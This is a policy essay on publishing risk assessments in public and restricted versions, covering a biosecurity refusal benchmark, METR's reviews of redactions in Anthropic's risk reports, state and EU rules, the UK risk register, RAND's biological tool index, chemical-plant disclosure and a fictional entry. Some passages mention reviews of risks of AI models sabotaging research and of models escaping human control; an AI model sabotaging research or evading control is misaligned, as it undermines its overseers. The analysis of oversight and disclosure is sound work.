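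SecureBio was more open with BioTIER, a benchmark of when models refuse biological questions. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts: 249 that a model should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. The best model with downloadable weights refused fewer than half.

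The announcement reports how named models' behaviour changed over three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts after an update, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. The announcement doesn't name the model that refused least, or list the topics where it found "stark topical gaps" in safeguards. Only developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the prompts. SecureBio runs a public tracker because safeguards change so often and because it hopes to push developers to improve them.

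Withholding the topics probably protects more than withholding a model's name would. Anyone can find out whether a chatbot refuses a question by asking it, and Swire expected secrecy to fail in such cases. An attacker would need much longer to discover which of hundreds of topics the safeguards miss. Many of the models that seldom refused were also old or small, and a model with little knowledge gives an attacker no great advantage even if it answers everything. A list that combined refusal rates with capability scores would be more useful to an attacker, and readers can assemble one if both are public.

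Naming a model as a risk does the most good when its developer can still change it. Google was able to add refusals for every user of a model that runs on its own computers. A developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so naming such a model mainly warns governments and influences the next release. The same difference matters for the Global Risk Index, which scores AI-enabled biological tools.

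### How METR checks redactions

Readers of a redacted report can't judge what was removed, but someone who has read both the redacted and full versions can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025. Its reviews cover dangers such as a model sabotaging research or AI speeding up AI development. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, but the same procedure would work for those subjects.

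Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its sabotage risk report, internal documents and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. The question about disagreements is the most useful to readers, because they can usually ignore a redaction that changes no conclusion.

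Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details about training and about differences between models. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the cuts, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. The one cut that mattered concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models, and METR recommended a public summary. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, but did not publish the estimate.

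METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR wanted the public-safety label to mention operational security as well, and thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. It otherwise agreed with the redactions, and the redacted text did not greatly affect its conclusions.

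#### Evidence left out without a black bar

A company can also avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of its report. METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered a section that had no redactions to assess but relied heavily on unpublished material, including a survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this material out.

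METR still found a mistake through its access to correspondence. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 people believed the model met a certain danger threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct this, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes, and recommended the original to readers. Ordinary readers could not have found the error, because the published sentence contained no sign of it.

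Anthropic could have vetoed that review. A veto creates the same problem as a short report, since readers can't know whether harsher reviews went unpublished. This is less worrying here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic also allowed the publication of a review in which METR called the evidence inadequate, although METR agreed that the risk was very low based on evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) as well, but didn't use it or redact anything.

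#### November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk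 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, omitted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the passages that differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

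The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the doubt about a threshold. The same could happen to a threat ranking if an agency published an unqualified "moderate" for an entry that its own experts had nearly placed in the top level. Whoever checks the redactions should also check that the public version conveys as much uncertainty as the private one.

In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), replying for the company on 4 December, refused because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that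 can read it in private. He seems right, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A leak of this report would mainly help Anthropic's competitors, a different harm from showing a terrorist how to make a weapon.

### What the law requires

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact these summaries where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore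 compare the two versions later, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to do so before publication.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also make large developers publish their safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

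The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories disclose more to officials than to the public. They send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, redacted only where national-security law requires it. They publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

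Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence published so that researchers can develop those standards. Her argument is about loss of control, where the methods are newest. Chemical and biological benchmarks are more developed, and an auditor could already use the STREAM checklist to identify what a company had left out of its report.

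## Splitting a ranking into public and restricted versions

AI companies only recently began writing public and private versions of the same risk report. Governments and research institutes have divided other documents in several ways. The UK publishes a register of national risks based on a classified assessment. The Global Risk Index, from the research institute RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives the number of biological AI tools that look dangerous but reportedly doesn't name them. A 1999 US law led to a system that let anyone read the worst-case scenarios for chemical plants, but only on paper in a supervised room.

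| | UK register | Global Risk Index | Chemical-plant law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, with bands for likelihood and impact | Method, categories of tool and totals for each level of concern | The rest of each plant's safety plan |
| Withheld | Some highly sensitive risks, and details that officials have a specific reason to exclude | Names of the 57 tools assessed | Worst-case sections, from the internet |
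| Who gets the rest | Officials with access to the classified assessment | Trusted governments, under a planned successor | Officials and emergency planners, and the public a few plants at a time |
| Who checks the split | Expert panels challenge the scores, but the government's guide names no outside checker of omissions | RAND's project page names nobody | Two agencies set it through a public rule-making |

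### The UK register and its classified source

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and is written for businesses, charities and emergency planners.

The 2023 edition changed how officials divide the public and restricted versions. In *Foreword*, Dowden, then deputy prime minister, described it as the first register to draw directly on the classified assessment. He wrote that the government had left information out only where it had a specific reason, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Under a rule like this, officials have to justify withholding a passage but not publishing it. That should discourage them from withholding things just because nobody will blame them for it. But the foreword doesn't connect its reasons to particular omissions, so readers can't tell whether a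 detail was left out for national security or for commercial confidentiality.

The government released the 2026 edition on 14 July. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls the approach "transparent by default", but also acknowledges that some highly sensitive areas are missing or have no entry of their own. It describes seven new risks:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
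- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Defence Online also counted seven, but its list includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide doesn't mention. Defence Online may have been describing the criminal-justice entry.

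Most of these entries give attackers little new information. Hackers had already attacked water companies, and the 2024 outage was widely reported. The new edition also rates unknown diseases as a much more serious risk than the 2017 edition did, before Covid-19. Planners now have to prepare for a new pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

#### How the register scores malicious threats

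The register rates each risk on five-point scales for impact and likelihood. The impact scale runs from minor to catastrophic and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The likelihood scale runs from below 0.2% to above 25%. It covers a two-year period for malicious threats and a five-year period for all other risks, because the government thinks malicious threats change faster.

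The guide explains the two periods, but its chart shows all the risks together, so readers who compare an attack with a flood can easily miss that the periods differ. An attack with a 4% chance over two years falls in the 1% to 5% band. If the chance stays constant, the same attack has a 9.7% chance over five years, which would put it one band higher.

ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* describes how officials judged malicious threats by how vulnerable the targets were, whether anyone intended to attack them and whether those people could succeed. The chart combines these judgements into one likelihood. This is a good way to split a ranking because an attacker would most like to know about vulnerability, and a low score doesn't show whether a target is well defended or terrorists have little interest in it. A hospital planning for the consequences of an attack can usually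 manage without knowing which.

Officials also averaged all the cyber risks into a single point on the chart, which can hide the most likely ones. If one kind of cyber attack has a 20% chance and four others have a 1% chance each, the average is 4.8%, and the chart would show a likelihood one band below that of the most likely attack. Companies exposed to that attack would need to hear about it some other way. The 2026 guide still gives cyber attacks one number on its chart, although two of the new risks are cyber attacks on particular targets.

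According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the department or agency responsible for each risk assesses its likelihood and impact, and panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessment. The panels are a sensible defence against groupthink, but challenging a score is different from checking what the public version leaves out. Panel members with clearance could probably do both with little extra work, since they will already know the entry.

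### The Global Risk Index

In a talk for RAND Europe, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) explains how the researchers chose which tools to assess. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting the properties of pathogens. Of these, 890 came from published literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The researchers judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, then picked 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. They scored each of the 57 on the misuse it could assist and on how mature and available it was.

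RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were Red, which indicates high concern, 15 were Amber, which calls for case-by-case assessment, and 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study with matching figures and adds that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source.

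#### The missing names

Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, report that the Index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. They interpret this as a deliberate attempt by the Index's researchers to limit an information hazard, and they followed the same practice in their own paper. RAND's project page gives no reason for the decision.

This reading is plausible because an attacker who wanted a Red tool and had only the public totals would have to search more than a thousand candidates. A list of the 13 names would eliminate about 99% of them, and the attacker could download eight of the listed tools for free. An expert would search faster, since most categories are irrelevant to any one attack, but the list would still save them time.

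Leaving out the names also hampered a paper that Manlangit and colleagues wrote at a hackathon in April 2026. They wanted to find out which American and British rules applied to the tools in the Index. Since they didn't know what those tools were, they used Epoch AI's public database of 361 protein-engineering models and assigned 103 of the models to countries, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the UK. They acknowledge that the database leaves out some influential protein-design tools and that their list is only a stand-in for the one in the Index. Nobody without access to the names in the Index can tell how many of its Red tools are on their list.

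The researchers found no binding rule in either country that applies to an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make the protein. That conclusion doesn't depend much on which tools they studied, but outsiders can't test whether a particular Red tool deserves its score without knowing which tool it is. A developer who thought the researchers had misunderstood a tool couldn't object without first learning that it was on the list.

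The researchers could solve part of this by privately warning the developers of the five Red tools that aren't fully open source, who may still be able to restrict access or add safeguards. Warning the developers of the other eight could affect only their next release. Neither Zakaria's slides nor RAND's project page mentions whether anyone contacted the developers.

#### The planned observatory

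RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will update its assessments as new tools appear. A public website will show summaries and charts, while trusted governments will get detailed dashboards and early alerts. Developers will get a calculator that estimates their own tool's risk from its features and release plan, and points them to voluntary safeguards. The calculator is a good idea because it lets developers use the method without revealing the scores of other people's tools.

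RAND plans gated access only for governments, which could exclude some defenders. According to Zakaria, the 57 tools came from 24 countries and the full set from 76, and some of those countries' governments will presumably not count as trusted. Companies that make DNA to order might need the detail more than many ministries do, because they have to recognise what the tools can design.

Frequent updates to the public totals could reveal which tools are rated Red, a problem the original Index didn't have because it was a single snapshot. If someone releases a new protein-design tool on Monday and the public count of Red tools in that category rises from four to five on Thursday, readers can guess which tool was added without seeing the dashboard. RAND could avoid this by updating the public totals only every few months, after several tools have entered each category, while still alerting governments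 at once.

Restriction labels need to be kept up to date. Some of Zakaria's published slides, including one that lists the recommendations, are marked "not cleared for public release". The file's title indicates that RAND prepared it for publication, so this is probably a leftover label, not a leak. But people who often see that warning on harmless slides will take it less seriously on a secret document.

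### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

In the 1990s the United States planned to publish information very close to a threat ranking. Under the Clean Air Act, plants with large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a safety plan by 21 June 1999. Each plan estimated how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance. Anyone who put the plans in a database could sort the country's chemical plants by the number of people an attack might harm.

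The EPA had planned to post everything online. Security officials, including the FBI, objected, and the EPA agreed to leave out the worst cases. But anyone could still request the data under freedom-of-information law and post it.

Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which President Clinton signed on 5 August 1999. According to an EPA and FBI notice of the same title (1999), the law barred government officials from disclosing the worst-case sections to the public. The law also required plants to hold public meetings about their risks. In the Congressional Record, a House supporter promised that the law would keep local people informed about nearby plants while protecting national security.

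The government had to assess the risks and benefits of disclosure before writing permanent rules. The Justice Department concluded that posting the scenarios online would make a terrorist or criminal attack more likely by helping people choose targets. The EPA concluded that public disclosure would probably reduce accidents, because companies that had to reveal how many neighbours they endangered would have a reason to store less of a chemical or switch to a safer one. The two conclusions are compatible, but they didn't establish how many prevented accidents would justify one more attack.

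#### The reading rooms

The EPA and Department of Justice proposed a compromise in April 2000 and announced the final rule that August (EPA and Department of Justice 2000). The government set up 55 reading rooms in federal buildings around the country. Visitors could read the scenarios and take notes, but not make photocopies. They could look up ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus any that might affect the area where they lived or worked.

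The monthly limit mattered more than the ban on photocopying. At ten plants a month, one person would have needed 125 years to read the entries for all of the roughly 15,000 plants. A family could find out about the plant down the road, but nobody could easily work out which plant in the country was the worst. The government had kept the entries available while withholding their ranking. A campaign group with 125 volunteers could have copied the whole set in a year, but would have struggled to do so unnoticed.

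The same approach could work for a threat ranking with hundreds of local entries, such as hospitals or waterworks. It wouldn't help with the National Academies' 2018 ranking, since anyone could read all twelve capabilities in one visit.

The law did not restrict the executive summary of each plan, where many companies had briefly described their worst-case scenario. Campaigners posted the summaries online. In 2004, about five years after Congress restricted the full version, the EPA stopped requiring companies to describe the scenarios in the summary. Anyone who splits a ranking should therefore check the summary, press release and slides as carefully as the main text.

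Right-to-know campaigners thought the rule did more to protect companies from embarrassment than to protect their neighbours from terrorists. Few people would travel to a federal building to copy figures by hand, and a newspaper couldn't compare all the plants in its state. After the attacks of September 2001, opinion in government shifted toward tighter restriction, and the EPA took even the unrestricted parts of the plans off its website.

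Totals remained available. In 2003 GAO published the EPA's count of 123 plants where a worst-case release could endanger more than a million people. Congress could judge from this count how serious the problem was, and the plants were not identified to potential attackers. But the count put no pressure on any particular company, and that pressure had been the EPA's main argument for disclosure.

It is hard to say whether the restriction was worth it, because there is no record of whether the reading rooms prevented an attack or whether more publicity would have prevented an accident.

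### How the substation analysis leaked

A law and a national system protected the chemical-plant scenarios. Neither protected an unpublished analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the US transmission grid, and The Wall Street Journal reported its findings in March 2014. After gunmen damaged a substation in California in 2013, the commission's staff had modelled which of the country's substations mattered most. According to the newspaper, losing nine of about 55,000 on a hot day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout.

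The Journal didn't print the list of substations, so readers learned that a small attack could have enormous effects but not where to carry it out. This made the article mainly an attention hazard. The commission was lucky, because reporters, not officials, had decided what to leave out. The commission's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, still condemned the publication of sensitive information about the grid.

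The Energy Department's inspector general then investigated how the commission had handled the material. An early alert in April 2014 found that at least one document should have been classified when the staff created it. The commission might also have shown the material to government and industry officials in unsecured settings. The full report in January 2015 found that staff had shared analyses of the grid's weaknesses inconsistently, without making sure that anyone had properly assessed their sensitivity.

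So the restriction had failed before the newspaper heard about the analysis. People who receive an unmarked slide can reasonably assume they may discuss it, and nobody can trace a leak without a record of who saw the slide. The earlier calculation of leak risk depended on the number of recipients, which an agency doesn't know if it shares its work informally.

Protecting the substations didn't require secrecy, but publicity wasn't the immediate cause of the protection. Five days before the article appeared, the commission had ordered the industry's standards body to write mandatory physical security rules. Under those rules, each company identifies its own critical substations. The list stays confidential, but someone unaffiliated with the company must verify the assessment and review the security plan.

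### Drafting the two versions

An agency can avoid most of these faults if it plans both versions before anyone writes an entry. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, from RAND's biosecurity centre, recommends something similar for research. Researchers assess the hazard while writing the proposal, again within about eight weeks of starting, and once more at the end. An independent body can join the review, and riskier projects may continue if the researchers limit what they publish about methods or data. For a ranking, the agency could follow these steps.

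1. **Name the readers.** List who will get the restricted version, what each of them can do about the threats, and how the document will reach them. Choose the outside reader now too.
2. **Fix the public format.** Decide which parts of an entry will be public before scoring anything, and use the same parts for every entry. Otherwise, as with AI companies' test reports, readers can learn something from which entries are short.
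3. **Mark the text as it is written.** Put a label on each passage, including slides and drafts, and keep a record of every copy. Commission staff who had done this would have known what they could show to whom.
4. **Write the public version separately.** Blacking out the restricted version leaves gaps whose size and position give something away. A new text can also explain what the reader should do, which matters more to a hospital than most of the deleted detail.
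5. **Give a reason for every omission.** "Security" is too vague. The reason should identify the harm that publication might cause and what would have to change before the agency could publish.
6. **Set a review date.** Use the same date for all the omissions, because a special date for one of them could show when a company expects to finish a repair. A leak or an attempted attack should bring the review forward.
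7. **Have the outside reader compare the versions.** Like METR with Anthropic's reports, this person should check whether the reasons are true and whether the public text conveys the same conclusion and the same doubt. The reader should also compare the public text with last year's edition, the press release and anything else an attacker might put beside it.
8. **Plan for a leak.** Send each recipient only the entries they can act on, and decide in advance what the agency will tell the public if one gets out.

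The outside reader needs the right to publish a short statement without the agency's approval. The reader can agree not to reveal restricted details, and a security officer can check the statement for them, but the officer shouldn't be able to remove criticism.

#### A fictional entry, written twice

Many cities test sewage for viruses to detect outbreaks early. In this invented example, an agency worries that someone could feed false results into the system. The companies, numbers and people are fictional.

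| Part of the entry | Public version | Version for cleared readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone sends false results from automated sewage-testing machines to the national monitoring network, and hospitals respond to an outbreak that isn't happening. | Same text. |
| Level of concern | Moderate. Four of the seven assessors chose moderate and three chose high. | Same text. |
| Reasons | An attacker would need computing skills but no knowledge of biology. A false alarm would waste drugs and staff time, and people might ignore the next real one. | Same text, plus: in an authorised test, a team inserted a false result on its second day. Network staff noticed 31 hours later. |
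| Gap in defences | The network can't verify where some of its results come from. | Machines made by Halden and Orrery send results without a digital signature. They account for 310 of the 900 machines in use. |
| What to do | Before cancelling operations, hospitals should telephone the regional laboratory to confirm an alarm. | Same text, plus: Halden will supply a fix by 26 February 2027. Orrery has not given a date. |
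| Omission A | Makers and number of machines. An attacker could use these to find a machine that still has the fault. We will publish them once the makers have fixed it. | Nothing omitted. |
| Omission B | Results of a security test. These would show an attacker how much time there is before staff notice. We will publish them once a new test shows that staff notice within an hour. | Nothing omitted. |
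| Omission C | Repair dates. These would show how long the fault will remain. We will publish them with A. | Nothing omitted. |
| Next review | 1 April 2027 for every omission in the ranking, or sooner after a leak or an attempted attack. | Same text, plus the name of the official responsible. |
| Outside reader | Marta Lindqvist, a retired hospital planner with no financial ties to the agency or the makers, read both versions. She agrees with the level and with omissions A and C. She would have published part of B, because it might push the network to improve. | Same text, plus her full comments. |

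Both versions give the same level and report the same disagreement among the assessors. A hospital can act on the instruction to call the laboratory without knowing anything about Halden or Orrery, so the most useful part of the entry didn't need to be secret.

The public text refers to "some" results because a more precise phrase could reveal what the first omission removed. If the agency wrote that about a third of the machines had the fault, anyone with market data could look for makers whose shares added up to a third. Lindqvist would have to try this herself, and comparing the two versions wouldn't be enough because the market data would be in a sales brochure.

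Cities that own the faulty machines need more than the public version, but they don't need the test results. The agency could send them a third version with the makers' names and temporary precautions. If those 310 machines belong to 60 cities, the names may well leak before April. The agency should therefore leave the test results out of this version, so that a leak would reveal which machines are faulty but not how long an attacker would have.

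On 1 April the agency would reconsider each omission. If both makers had finished their repairs, it would publish A and C, and it would publish B if the new test had gone well. If Orrery still hadn't fixed its machines, the agency would have to write a new reason for keeping the company's name secret, and Lindqvist would read that too. She might reasonably ask whether secrecy was still protecting the public or had begun to protect Orrery, whose customers would probably have demanded a repair months earlier if they had all known about the fault.
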